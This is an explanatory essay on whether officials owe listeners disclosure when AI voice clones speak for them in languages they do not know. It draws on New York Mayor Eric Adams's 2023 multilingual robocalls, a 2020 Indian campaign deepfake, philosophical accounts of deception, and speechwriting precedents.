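# Disclosure and authenticity when public officials speak through AI-generated voices

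## How an official's voice is put into another language

Software can now give a mayor or a minister a voice in a language the official has never learned. The result is synthetic speech, which is audio generated by software rather than recorded from a person saying those words. When the software uses recordings of a particular person to make the speech sound like them, the generated voice is called a voice clone. Governments have good reason to want this technology because it could improve language access, which means making public information and services usable by people who do not speak the government's main language. But a listener who hears the mayor speaking Mandarin on the phone may not realize that the speech is synthetic, and people disagree about what explanation the mayor's office owes that listener. This disagreement arose in New York City in October 2023 over a set of automated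 calls from Eric Adams, then the city's mayor.

### The New York calls

The calls became public on 16 October 2023, when Adams was presenting the city's new plan for artificial intelligence and a chatbot for small businesses. A reporter pointed out that a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in English and asked why the chatbot was in English. Adams replied that the city had already started doing "robocalls with my voice in many different languages", and that people stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. The exchange appears in the City of New York's official transcript, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023).

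The languages were Spanish, Yiddish, Mandarin, Cantonese and Haitian Creole, and the main purpose was to promote city hiring events. A day later Adams also mentioned town halls, in the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Holds In-Person Media Availability* (2023). *More AI shenanigans*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces a New York Times report that also lists concerts. These are official communications, which a public office sends as part of its duties, rather than campaign messages seeking votes. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, led the project, which had begun weeks earlier according to The Forward's *NYC mayor ‘speaks’ to constituents in Yiddish*. The city used Voice Lab, a program from ElevenLabs, and officials put the cost at about $32,000.

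StateScoop's *NYC Mayor Eric Adams using AI to make robocalls in other languages* reports the count City Hall gave by email: more than 5,000 calls in Spanish, more than 250 in Yiddish, more than 160 in Mandarin, 89 in Cantonese and 23 in Haitian Creole, or roughly 5,500 in total. In the same email, a spokesperson said the city had reached almost 4 million New Yorkers by robocall since March 2022. That figure covers the city's whole calling programme, which began about a year and a half before the cloned calls. The calls in the five languages come to about 0.14% of it. The experiment was tiny for a city where more than 1.5 million people speak Spanish at home. If the whole $32,000 went on these calls, each one cost nearly six dollars.

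None of the calls carried a disclosure, meaning a notice the audience can perceive that AI generated or altered the speech. When a reporter asked Adams whether the calls told people that he did not speak Mandarin, he said no. He argued that people who ring a service line often get an AI already and care only about the answer to their question. His main defence was access. He said many New Yorkers cannot follow the message when they are called, so they never learn about a hiring hall nearby. Adams said people at those halls had told him they heard the call in their own language, and he mentioned speakers of Bengali and Urdu, though neither language is on City Hall's list. He left the ethics of the practice to "the philosophical people" and said his own job was to run the city.

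The sharpest criticism came from Albert Fox Cahn, executive director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog group. "The mayor is making deep fakes of himself," Cahn told the Associated Press (Izaguirre, 2023, *Eric Adams' revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*). Cahn agreed that the city needed announcements in every language New Yorkers speak, but he called it Orwellian, and "a creepy vanity project", to spend public money convincing people that Adams spoke those languages himself. Annika Marlen Hinze, a political scientist at Fordham University, similarly welcomed the extra languages but found the initiative "strangely deceiving", according to Our Time Press' *Mayor Adams Launches Artificial Intelligence to Improve City Services*.

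Readers who commented at Language Log mostly sided with the mayor. One asked how the calls differed in principle from Adams reading out a phonetic translation. Another thought "deepfake" applied only to imitations made without consent. A third said Adams had fully disclosed the use of AI and so saw no intent to deceive. Calling this full disclosure is generous, because Adams told reporters about the AI only after the calls had gone out, and the people who answered them heard nothing about it.

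An authorised synthetic voice is a voice clone used with the consent, and for the purposes, of the official it imitates. A deepfake, in everyday use, is a deceptive AI imitation of a person, though European Union law defines the word more broadly, regardless of consent. *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) describes an example of the everyday kind. In December 2026, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass denounced a 23-second clip on the social network X, saying it was a fake that used her voice to make harmful remarks about immigrants. Adams, by contrast, had agreed to the use of his voice, and the message came from his own office. Cahn's phrase blurs that difference, but it does capture a problem that Adams's consent cannot settle, since he cannot consent on behalf of listeners who may get a false impression.

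Critics also feared that the calls would encourage impostors. Cahn's group made a parody in which Adams greets New Yorkers in Klingon and an Elvish language. It took about ten minutes and $50, using audio from the mayor's podcast. At the press conference on 17 October, a reporter played a clone of Adams's voice praising the New York Post, which had taken five minutes to make, and asked why the city's calls had no spoken caveat at the start or end. Adams answered that guns and knives are tools too, and that restricting abuse is a job for lawmakers. That same week, the NPR host Scott Simon called the calls themselves perhaps "more absurd than harmful" but worried about what other people would do with the technique (Simon, 2023). Three months later someone sent out a fake call in President Biden's voice, and NBC New York reported that researchers at a rival firm said they had all but confirmed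 it came from ElevenLabs' platform. None of this shows that Adams made faking easier, since Cahn's group needed only podcast audio and most mayors have hours of speech online.

### From script to telephone

Adams said that "once you put the script in", the voice could come out in any language, but the process involves several other steps. Staff write a script, normally in the government's main language, and a translator or translation program puts it into the target language. Sometimes a person who knows that language checks the text. Software clones the official's voice from samples and uses the clone to read the translation aloud, a step called text-to-speech synthesis. An automatic dialler then calls a list of telephone numbers and plays the audio.

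Engineers train a voice-cloning model on a large amount of recorded speech from many people, from which it learns how words sound and how voices differ. *X-Voice* (2026), a model that covers 30 languages, was trained on 420,000 hours of speech. The model can then take a short sample of a new voice and generate new speech with the same timbre. Engineers call this method "zero-shot" because it requires no further training on that speaker. Making the voice pronounce a language the person has never spoken is harder. X-Voice does this by converting text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, a single set of symbols for the sounds of human speech, so that the model receives every language in the same form.

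The official may do very little. He or she has to consent and should approve the script, but the voice samples can come from old recordings. The trade report *NYC Mayor Adams Uses AI Voice Clone for Multilingual Robocalls* (2023) describes the New York calls as entirely AI-rendered from text in each language. If so, Adams did not need to speak the messages aloud, even in English.

Errors enter mainly at translation and at synthesis. A mistranslation, such as a wrong address for the job fair, comes out fluent and in a voice the listener recognises, so the listener has no way of noticing it. Bad synthesis is audible at once, and it seems to have affected New York's Yiddish call. The city refused to release the recordings until Hell Gate, a local news outlet, threatened a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Several Yiddish speakers then found the call almost unintelligible, as Ynetnews' *Oy Vey*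 reports, and one newspaper transcribed the greeting "sholom aleichem" as "shlooom eleikhem". Adams knows no Yiddish and could not have caught this, but some of his closest aides were fluent, as The Forward noted at the time. One of them could have checked the short message in a few minutes.

AI dubbing starts from a recorded speech instead of a script. It replaces the speaker's words with a translated version in a synthetic voice, often a clone of the speaker's own. ElevenLabs released a tool for it on 10 October 2023, six days before Adams's announcement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining auto dubbing*, sets out the sequence that commercial products follow:

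1. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
2. A translation system translates the transcript, under a time limit, because each new sentence has to last about as long as the original.
3. A synthesiser speaks the translation, stretching or squeezing each utterance to fit its slot.
4. The software mixes the new voice with the background sound, and some systems also redraw the speaker's mouth to match.

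Here the official gives the speech. YouTube's newer dubs also carry over the pitch, intonation and energy of the original, so some of the delivery is the speaker's too. Anyone who knows both languages can compare the dub with the original. But dubbing involves more automated steps, and each can introduce errors. If the speech recognition gets a word wrong, the wrong word is translated, and the time limit can favour shorter translations. YouTube lets its users review each dubbed track before publication, but a mayor who cannot understand the dub is in no better position to check it than Adams was with the Yiddish call.

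With either method, an office can tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated or mark the audio so that software can detect it. A spoken sentence at the start of a call is a disclosure to listeners, and so is the "auto-dubbed" label that YouTube attaches to its tracks. A machine-readable mark can be a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the sound that listeners cannot hear, or metadata, which is information that travels with the file. These marks can help a platform or an investigator identify synthetic audio afterwards, but they don't inform a person listening on the phone, and an ordinary phone call doesn't carry metadata because it delivers only the sound. Authentication is proof that a message comes from the office it claims to come from and that nobody has altered it. Neither disclosure nor a machine-readable mark provides that proof, since a swindler can also truthfully announce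 that a voice is AI.

### The technique in 2026

The kind of voice translation New York bought from a specialist company in 2023 is now close to an ordinary feature of video platforms. YouTube announced in February 2026 that its automatic dubbing was "available to everyone", in 27 languages, and it is on by default for eligible creators. Meta's version is opt-in, uses a clone of the creator's voice and carries the label "Translated with Meta AI". YouTube dubs English into 20 languages but most other languages only into English, as Rijo notes, which suits an English-speaking mayor. The models have also become smaller. X-Voice has 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and clones voices across languages about as well as models with billions.

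The speech is also very clear. When *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a system covering 14 languages, clones an English voice speaking English, the word error rate is about 1.5%. The character error rate for Chinese voices speaking Chinese is under 1%. Cloning a voice within its own language is easier than moving it into another, as Adams's calls required. Quality also depends on the language and the subject. Human raters preferred the clones of *Voxtral TTS* (2026) to those of an ElevenLabs model in 68.4% of comparisons overall and 72.9% for Arabic, but the two were even in Dutch. *One Voice, Many Tongues* (2026), a study of scientific speech, found that technical vocabulary remains difficult, and a notice full of the names of agencies and benefits could well cause similar problems.

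Speech can be clear without sounding like the mayor, and human listeners provide the better evidence of resemblance. In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, using the voices of 100 public figures. They answered "same" 69% of the time for two genuine recordings of one speaker made on different occasions, 59% when one of the two was a clone of that speaker, and 27% when the clone was of somebody else. Even genuine pairs were often judged to be different people because listeners are poor at matching voices they don't know, and in more than three-quarters of the trials they did not identify the speaker. All the speech was in English, so the study doesn't show how well a mayor's clone would fare in Mandarin. On whether clones sound human at all, Tang and Groh cite earlier work in which listeners could not reliably identify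 them as synthetic.

Police say that scammers have also used these tools to clone a sheriff's voice and impersonate him, according to Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*. Real speech now attracts suspicion too. In August 2026 Zohran Mamdani, Adams's successor, spoke Mandarin in a video promoting a lottery for free Broadway tickets, and people online wondered whether he was faking it with AI. He had studied the language in high school. During the election campaign, Jake Blumencranz, a Republican state legislator, had thought Mamdani's Spanish too good to be genuine and commissioned an analysis that reported signs of digital alteration. Mamdani replied with a blooper reel, as The Straits Times' *Mamdani speaks Mandarin to promote Broadway, and gets good reviews* (2026) recounts.

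A New Yorker who answers the phone and hears the mayor speaking Mandarin could be listening to a recording, an authorised clone or a fraud, and can't easily tell which by ear. If the call is authorised, City Hall knows several things the listener doesn't: that the call comes from the city, that software made the voice and that the mayor doesn't speak Mandarin. It also knows whether he approved the words and whether any Mandarin speaker checked them. The question for disclosure is which of these facts the listener has a claim to know.

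## What a voice tells its listeners, and when it deceives them

A New Yorker who hears the mayor announce a job fair in Mandarin learns from the words when and where the fair is. The voice may also lead the listener to conclude, without much thought, that the message comes from City Hall, that the mayor approved it, that he chose the words, that he said them aloud, that he speaks Mandarin, and that he made some effort for his Mandarin-speaking constituents. When a mayor who knows the language records his own call, most of these conclusions are true, and nobody has a reason to distinguish between them. When the call uses a voice clone, only some of them are true.

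### Three roles in one voice

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the sound. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words express and who answers for them. People usually assume that one individual fills all three roles, but a clerk who reads a deposition aloud animates another person's words. So does a simultaneous interpreter, whose principal may be reading out a text that an aide wrote. Goffman points out that the clerk and the interpreter speak for someone else openly.

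In a cloned call the mayor is still the principal. He speaks for his office, and if job-seekers turn up to a locked hall, his administration has to answer for it. The authors are his staff and a translator, and the animator is software. Goffman noted that a human animator can share the work with a loudspeaker or a telephone. Voice clones are different, though a defender of the calls might want to add them to that list. A telephone carries sounds that somebody made, but Adams never made the sounds in the Mandarin call.

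Goffman's roles don't cover the last two conclusions, about the mayor's Mandarin and his effort, which listeners infer from the performance. Most adults need years of study to speak Mandarin fluently, so anyone who thinks the mayor is the animator will also assume he has done that study.

| What a listener may conclude | Goffman's role | Is it true of an authorised synthetic voice in a language the official doesn't know? |
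|---|---|---|
| The message comes from the office | Principal | Yes |
| The official approved it | Principal | Yes, if the official approved this script and not just the general use of the voice |
| The official chose the words | Author | Seldom: staff usually write the script, and a translator or a program chooses the words in the new language |
| The official said the words aloud | Animator | No |
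| The official speaks the language | None | No |
| The official made an effort for this audience | None | Partly: the office paid for the call, but the official did not learn the language |

AI dubbing misleads listeners slightly less than a script read by a clone of the official's voice, because the official gave the speech in another language and may have written it.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

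Cahn and Hinze criticised the New York calls but did not accuse Adams of lying, and they were right not to. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying, which is making a statement that you believe to be false to another person, with the intention that the person believe it to be true. The philosopher Jennifer Saul drops the intention to deceive. On her definition, leaving aside metaphor, irony and slips of the tongue, people lie if they say something they believe to be false in what they take to be a "warranting context", where saying something amounts to vouching for it. Both definitions require a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a call that gives the right address for a hiring hall contains no such statement. A script that began "I am speaking to you today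 in Mandarin" would be much harder to defend.

Many of these philosophers use "mislead" to mean causing a false belief, on purpose or by accident. A true statement can mislead, as it does in what philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with the former boyfriend the night before.

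On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. A trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. People can deceive by wearing a wedding ring when they are unmarried or packing a bag for a trip they don't intend to take. They can also deceive about something other than what they are saying, such as by making a truthful statement in a faked accent, which is very close to using an undisclosed voice clone.

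Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Many, including Saul and Thomas Carson, think it does. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought that people could deceive without meaning to, and also by omission, when they let someone acquire or keep a false belief, for example when a parent never corrects a child's belief in Santa Claus. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, defines deception by function instead of intention. On this kind of account, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to, as with camouflage in animals.

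This dispute affects what we call a city government's offence more than whether the government is to blame. If City Hall never considered what Mandarin speakers would make of the voice, then on Saul's and Carson's view it misled them without deceiving them. It could still be at fault. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we often rightly hold people responsible for deceiving others unintentionally, for example when they should have taken more care to express the facts clearly. A government that sends out thousands of recorded messages has plenty of time to take that care.

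### The case against the undisclosed clone

The argument that an undisclosed clone deceives its listeners has four premises:

1. Listeners form a false belief because of the voice.
2. The speaker intends this, or at least foresees it.
3. The belief matters to the listeners.
4. No shared convention cancels the false impression.

Deception can produce a trivial belief, so the third premise is meant to show that listeners have grounds for complaint. The fourth addresses actors and novelists, who say false things without deceiving anyone.

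The best-known evidence of a false belief is Adams's own story about people who hadn't known he spoke Mandarin, but it is thin. Some of them may have been joking or paying him a compliment, and although he said in Izaguirre's report that it happened "all the time", City Hall counted only a little over 160 calls in Mandarin. Still, one would expect people to make this mistake. Barrington (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned more than 200 speakers with software from ElevenLabs, New York's supplier. Participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in roughly four out of five cases. When asked whether a voice was synthetic, they recognised the AI-generated ones only about 60% of the time. Tang and Groh's listeners were harder to convince that a clone was the real speaker. But a call from the mayor's office presumably says whose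 voice it is, so the listener has less to work out. Anyone who believes the introduction and doesn't think of software will conclude that the mayor speaks Mandarin, or at least that he can read it aloud from a phonetic script.

Some listeners will note down the address without forming any belief about which languages the mayor speaks. They don't know how the city made the call, but the encyclopedia's entry distinguishes ignorance from being mistaken, and it is doubtful that anyone has deceived them.

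By the day of the press conference, Adams clearly knew what some people believed, because he told the story himself. What he intended is less clear. One test of whether a speaker intends a false belief or merely foresees it is whether the plan would fail if listeners knew the truth. A job-seeker who knows that software made the voice still learns where the hiring hall is, so that part of the plan did not depend on anyone's mistake. But Adams also said that the city was using the languages to "speak directly" to New Yorkers. If he wanted Mandarin speakers to feel that the mayor had personally addressed them in their language, the plan depended partly on their mistake.

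Some philosophers would say Adams intended to deceive listeners even if he only foresaw their mistake. Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, counts oblique intentions as intentions to deceive. People obliquely intend a result when they knowingly bring it about although it isn't their goal. On that view, Adams would have intentionally deceived the listeners of any call the city sent after he learned of the mistake, provided he expected more people to make it. He did not rush to correct anyone, and ended his defence of the calls to reporters with "ni hao", a Mandarin greeting.

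### What fluent Spanish does for a politician

Experiments on Spanish in American politics suggest that people care whether the mayor speaks Mandarin, and that a good accent matters a great deal.

In *Se Habla Español*, Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta (2023) played respondents a short campaign speech by an invented state legislator. Half heard that he was a white man named Josh Martin, and half that he was a Latino man named Josué Martínez. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, in which the candidate asked voters to trust him and promised to listen to their concerns. One bilingual actor recorded all the versions, giving the Spanish sentences an American accent in one and a native accent in another. The Spanish wording was identical, so any difference between those two versions came from the accent alone. Respondents said whether they would vote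 for the candidate, trusted him, liked him and would feel represented by him, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

In the first study, in October 2020, 503 Hispanic respondents gave the white candidate an average of 0.44 when he spoke only English and 0.63 when he used native-sounding Spanish. In a second study about a year later, with a thousand Hispanic respondents whose party loyalties better matched those of Hispanic voters, his score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Spanish with an American accent brought him no measurable gain in either study. The Latino candidate scored lower with accented Spanish than with English only, and native-sounding Spanish brought him no statistically significant gain. In *A Comment on "Se Habla Español"* (2024), cruz cortés, Lee and colleagues re-ran the analysis of the first study and reproduced all its main results, including when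 they kept only respondents who had passed the checks on whether they took in what they heard.

The effect drops sharply between the two studies, from 0.19 to 0.06, and the smaller figure is probably the better guide because its sample was larger and politically more representative. Zárate and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that Spanish signals commitment, since an outsider has to spend time and energy learning it. Their second study supports this. Hispanic respondents thought that candidates with native-sounding Spanish were more able and more willing to represent Hispanics than candidates who spoke only English, but they did not give the white candidate this credit for accented Spanish. This is the belief about effort from the table above, and a voice clone can create it even if the candidate never learned Spanish.

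Voice clones could also give more candidates a native accent, which voters reward. Zárate and colleagues examined the Spanish-language advertisements of candidates for the US House of Representatives from 2010 to 2018. Of the 62 white candidates who ran them, 79% spoke some Spanish on screen but only 3%, or about two people, sounded native. Cloning software could give the other 60 a native accent, but only if it works well. Yiddish speakers could barely understand New York's Yiddish call, so it is unlikely to have persuaded many people that Adams had learned the language.

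In *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements in English or in Spanish?*, Flores and Coppock (2017) used nearly identical advertisements that three real candidates had recorded in both languages, all in excellent Spanish. They showed one version or the other to bilingual Latinos who had passed a quiz in both languages. The Spanish version raised support for Jeb Bush, a Republican candidate for president, by 4.9 percentage points. It also raised support for Filemon Vela, a Democrat running for Congress in Texas, but not for Mike Coffman, a Republican running in Colorado. Because these viewers could follow either version, the gains are hard to explain as a simple preference for a message they could understand. Flores and Coppock couldn't explain Coffman's result, though they suggest that viewers may have found Bush's Spanish more authentic, perhaps because many people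 know that his wife is of Mexican heritage.

Coffman's Spanish advertisement lost him 18.7 points among viewers who spoke only English, while Vela's made no clear difference to them. A television advertisement in Spanish reaches many such viewers, but a phone call to a list of Spanish-speaking households mostly doesn't. A politician can therefore use calls to gain among Spanish speakers with little risk of losing points among people who speak only English.

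The effect may not be limited to Spanish or to the United States. *Could you please repeat it?* (Rodon i Casarramona, 2025) tested how listeners in Catalonia responded to standard and accented Catalan and Spanish. They generally trusted the speaker more when the speech had no accent, especially when it was in their own group's language.

All of these experiments concern political messages. A notice about a hiring hall doesn't ask for a vote, but the mayor who sends it will usually want the votes of the same listeners later. People also rank language well below policy when asked directly. In a 2019 poll that Zárate and colleagues cite, 33% of eligible Latino voters called a presidential candidate's ability to speak Spanish "very important", against 61% for having plans on issues of interest to Latinos. Even so, hearing good Spanish changed what people thought of a politician.

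### Whether everyone already understands

A practice that could mislead people deceives nobody if everyone understands it. The standard example in philosophy is the servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". The visitor knows this means she doesn't want to see him, and the servant relies on him knowing it. Ghostwriting is probably similar, since most adults know that politicians employ speechwriters, so the complaint that the mayor didn't choose the words is weak.

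Cloned phone calls had no such protection in 2023. The people in Adams's story would not have been surprised by his Mandarin if they had known that mayors use software for this. Campaigns already had a way to reach Spanish speakers without giving a false impression. Flores and Coppock note that Spanish advertisements often use a voice actor who talks about the candidate in the third person, which tells viewers nothing about the candidate's own Spanish. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a survey of public attitudes, classed lifelike AI calls "pretending the caller is the candidate or a volunteer" as deception. The label was the researchers' own, but they would probably not have chosen it for a practice that everyone took for granted.

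### Manoj Tiwari's Haryanvi

Adams's intentions were open to some doubt, but those of an Indian campaign three years earlier were much clearer. On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi voted for its legislative assembly, two videos of Manoj Tiwari circulated on WhatsApp. Tiwari led the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's governing party. He attacked the city's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, in English in one video and in Haryanvi in the other. Many migrant workers in Delhi speak Haryanvi, but Tiwari does not.

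VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) describes how The Ideaz Factory, a political communications firm, made the videos of Manoj Tiwari. The firm hired a dubbing artist to imitate Tiwari reading a new script, because it did not think its technology was ready to synthesise his voice. It then used AI software trained on his speeches to redraw his mouth in an existing video so that it matched the new words. The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* explains that in the original footage Tiwari was talking in Hindi about India's citizenship law, so he had never given the new speech in any language.

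According to VICE, the BJP vetted and approved the script. Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the party's digital operation in Delhi, said the Haryanvi videos let it approach voters convincingly "even if the candidate didn't speak the language of the voter". He was pleased with the response. Women in one WhatsApp group had said it was "heartening to watch our leader speak my language", and the party followed up with the English version for urban voters. Bakshi said the videos had gone to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. The second figure is doubtful because WhatsApp limited groups to 256 members at the time. The 5,800 groups could hold at most about 1.5 million people, so the rest would have had to see the videos through forwarding.

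All four premises are easier to establish here than in New York. The viewers in Bakshi's story believed that Tiwari was speaking their language and found it heartening, so it plainly mattered to them. The party wanted the video to convince viewers. Few Indian voters in 2020 could have expected a politician's lip movements to be faked. A few people in the groups noticed something odd about the mouth, but when VICE showed the videos to AltNews, a professional fact-checking site, its staff could not tell that the videos were fabricated. The Logical Indian concluded that viewers had been misled into thinking that Tiwari had taken the trouble to learn their first language.

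After VICE published its story, Bakshi changed his account, saying that the BJP was a victim and that someone had altered a Facebook video of Tiwari and sent it to the party. The Ideaz Factory declined to discuss how the work had come about. When Chowdhury (2020) asked India's Election Commission about the matter for *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*, a spokesperson said she knew of no such issue. The dispute, which nothing in the videos could settle, had soon spread to the two conclusions listeners are supposed to be able to draw safely from authorised speech: that the message comes from the organisation and that someone there approved it.

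### Three replies

A defender of cloned calls can start with consent. De Ruiter (2021) argues that the most distinctive wrong in deepfakes is portraying people in ways they would not be willing to be portrayed. Adams was willing, so on this account he was not wronged. Only the listeners could still have a complaint, and there are three good replies to it.

One defense is that the message was true. Sagar Vishnoi, The Ideaz Factory's chief strategist, said of the Tiwari video that there was "nothing fake apart from his voice" and that it carried the same message as the rest of the party's campaign. This answers a charge of lying, but people can deceive while telling the truth, as the faked accent shows. A true message does limit the harm, since someone who went to a hiring hall because of the Mandarin call found a hiring hall there. It also leaves room to argue that the calls were deceptive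 but justified. Miller (2026) argues in *The Honesty Crisis Surrounding Deepfakes* that creating and sharing deepfakes is typically dishonest, but Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, distinguish whether a deepfake is honest from whether it is permissible. If a city had no other way to tell people about jobs, a small deception about the mayor's Mandarin might be justified. But New York could have sent the same call with a sentence explaining the voice. Vishnoi said that the Tiwari video, too, should have carried a disclaimer that the voice was dubbed.

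The reply that the belief is harmless is stronger, since nobody loses money by thinking that Eric Adams speaks Mandarin. But the Spanish experiments suggest that such a belief can win a politician trust and votes, and voters won over this way are supporting the politician for something that never happened. The mistake can also cause practical trouble, for example if someone goes to meet the mayor without an interpreter. The people misled are also the least able to correct the mistake, because Adams explained the technology to reporters in English, while the calls went to people who the city believed needed Mandarin or Yiddish. Someone who got the call in Mandarin might never hear that software produced the mayor's Mandarin, though a New Yorker who reads the English-language press could find out within a day.

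Finally, audiences may learn to expect cloned voices, and an official's perfect Mandarin would then deceive no more people than a ghostwritten speech does. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, a philosophical paper, similarly argues that deepfakes call for a return to an old habit, since photographic trickery is not new and people had to be critical of pictures and written accounts before photography existed. It is plausible that audiences will adjust, and automatic dubbing on video platforms should speed up the adjustment. But people will learn at different times, and the fact that others have learned doesn't excuse a cloned-voice call to someone who hasn't.

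Honest speakers also lose out when listeners learn that voices can be faked. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports an argument by Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, that videos will carry less information once fakes are cheap and easy to make. The same could happen to fluency in a foreign language. Voters can treat good Spanish as a sign of commitment only while it is hard to acquire. Once they expect software, a politician who spent years learning the language will get no more credit than one who spent five minutes with a program. Mamdani has already faced suspicion of using software, though he spoke the Mandarin himself.

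## Speechwriters and interpreters as precedents

Presidents and mayors deliver speeches that other people wrote and rarely say so, and the public accepts this. Defenders of undisclosed voice clones can argue that a clone that speaks Mandarin is the same kind of help, so a mayor has no more duty to disclose the software than a president has to disclose a speechwriter. But people accept speechwriting on certain conditions, and a clone supplies something that no speechwriter does.

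### How far people accept ghostwriting

*Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (Knapp and Hulbert, 2017) defines ghostwriting as writing something for a client who will take the credit, with both agreeing to keep the writer's role hidden. It traces the practice to Athens in the fifth century BC, where Lysias wrote speeches for people to deliver in court. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton worked on George Washington's Farewell Address, and in the 1920s Warren Harding became the first president with an aide whose formal job was to write his remarks. Presidents have also come to give many more speeches, from about 16 a year under Abraham Lincoln to about 550 under Bill Clinton.

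Most adults know that public figures use speechwriters. Linda Riley and Stuart Brown surveyed business students for a 1996 study that Knapp and Hulbert describe. The students guessed that 84% of people in prominent positions use speechwriters, but they did not find the practice entirely acceptable. Most assumed that the speaker actively helps develop the speech, and most held the speaker responsible for any commitments in it, whoever wrote them. Business students in the 1990s are a narrow sample, but their answers suggest that people tolerate speechwriting partly because they assume the speaker helps write the speech.

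Other evidence also shows that speechwriting is more widely known than approved of. American Heritage's *Ghosts In The White House*, written while Dwight Eisenhower was president, calls the process "no secret" but mentions a television viewer who muttered cynically about who had "concocted" the latest speech. The Week's *Revenge of the ghostwriters* describes speechwriters as the people who write what "we like to pretend our speakers say". This pretence would deceive nobody if everyone shared it, but some people do not. In *Everyone is afraid of ghosts*, published on Pro Rhetoric, a site for professional speechwriters, a contributor describes explaining the job to a ten-year-old daughter, who answered at once, "That's wrong." The article also admits that the profession has always faced accusations of fraud.

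People who accept ghostwritten speeches don't necessarily accept ghostwriting elsewhere. Physics Today's *Should reforms stamp ghostwriting out of science communication* describes a 2011 Guardian commentary that called a false byline on an opinion article "an outright, direct lie", whatever one thinks of speeches. People had different expectations again on social media. In 2013 Barack Obama handed his Twitter account to Organizing for Action, a group that lobbied for his policies, without announcing it publicly. The account had 29.5 million followers at one count, and many of them presumably thought they were still following the president. They couldn't work out who was running the account from knowing that presidents have speechwriters, and knowing about speechwriters is similarly little help to a New Yorker who gets a call from the mayor in Mandarin.

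Not mentioning a speechwriter is more acceptable than faking evidence that there wasn't one. Raymond Moley, an aide to Franklin Roosevelt, drafted most of Roosevelt's 1933 inaugural address. According to Knapp and Hulbert, Roosevelt copied the draft out in his own handwriting and attached a note saying that he had started the manuscript at about 9 p.m. and finished at 1:30 a.m. Several biographies credited him alone before Moley published his evidence in 1966. Someone who accepts speechwriters could easily object to the handwritten copy and the note. A voice clone is more like that copy than like an unmentioned speechwriter, because it gives the audience false evidence that the official spoke the words himself.

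### Bormann's objection and the speechwriters' reply

Ernest Bormann, a communication scholar, made the best-known case against speechwriting in "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961), which Knapp and Hulbert quote at length. He argued that voters get to know candidates through what they say and write, so a candidate must "present himself as he really is". Bormann imagined a candidate with three collaborators, one quietly funny, one urbane and one with a subtle mind, who produce a speech that displays all three qualities. If the candidate is a different sort of person, Bormann said, the speech is a deceit. He also thought it inconsistent to accept ghostwritten speeches from presidents and businessmen while condemning students who hand in ghostwritten papers.

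The debate had little research to draw on. *The ghosts unmasked* (Einhorn, 1982) reviewed the literature two decades later and found it "shallow, scanty, and disorganized". Matthew Seeger, who replied to the critics in the 1980s, traced their objection to ancient ideas about the speaker's character, including the Roman ideal of the perfect orator. He returned to the subject in *Ethical issues in corporate speechwriting* (Seeger, 1992), which identified three assumptions behind executives' use of speechwriters: that executives are too busy to write their own speeches, that using a writer is little different from using an accountant or an engineer, and that the audience somehow knows the speaker has had help.

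The comparison with accountants is a good answer to anyone who thinks leaders should do all their own work. It doesn't answer Bormann's objection, which was about what the audience comes to believe, because people don't judge a chief executive's wit by the company's accounts. Only the assumption that listeners know about speechwriters answers that objection. If they know that a writer may have supplied the jokes, they won't treat them as good evidence of the speaker's wit.

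Working speechwriters add some conditions of their own. In *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024) surveyed 20 of them, including writers for several European prime ministers. Most rejected Bormann's argument, and one called it "ridiculous". That is unsurprising, since she found them through the profession's own conferences. Their accounts of how the work should be done are more informative. A writer for the vice-chancellor of Cambridge University said that no speaker should deliver a speech without entirely endorsing it. A writer for Sweden's prime minister had spent "hours and hours" talking with him and knew what he wanted to say. An American business speechwriter said the goal "isn't to turn the speaker into someone they're not". Others saw an ethical problem when speaker and writer collaborate too little, or when lobbyists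 write the speech.

The worry about lobbyists shows that who drafted a text can matter even when the speaker endorses it. Scott Pruitt, then Oklahoma's attorney general, sent the Environmental Protection Agency a letter accusing it of overestimating pollution from energy companies in his state. Reporters found that the letter closely followed a draft by Devon Energy, which had a financial interest in the question. Pruitt was answerable for the letter because he had sent it on official paper, but its readers would still have wanted to know who drafted it.

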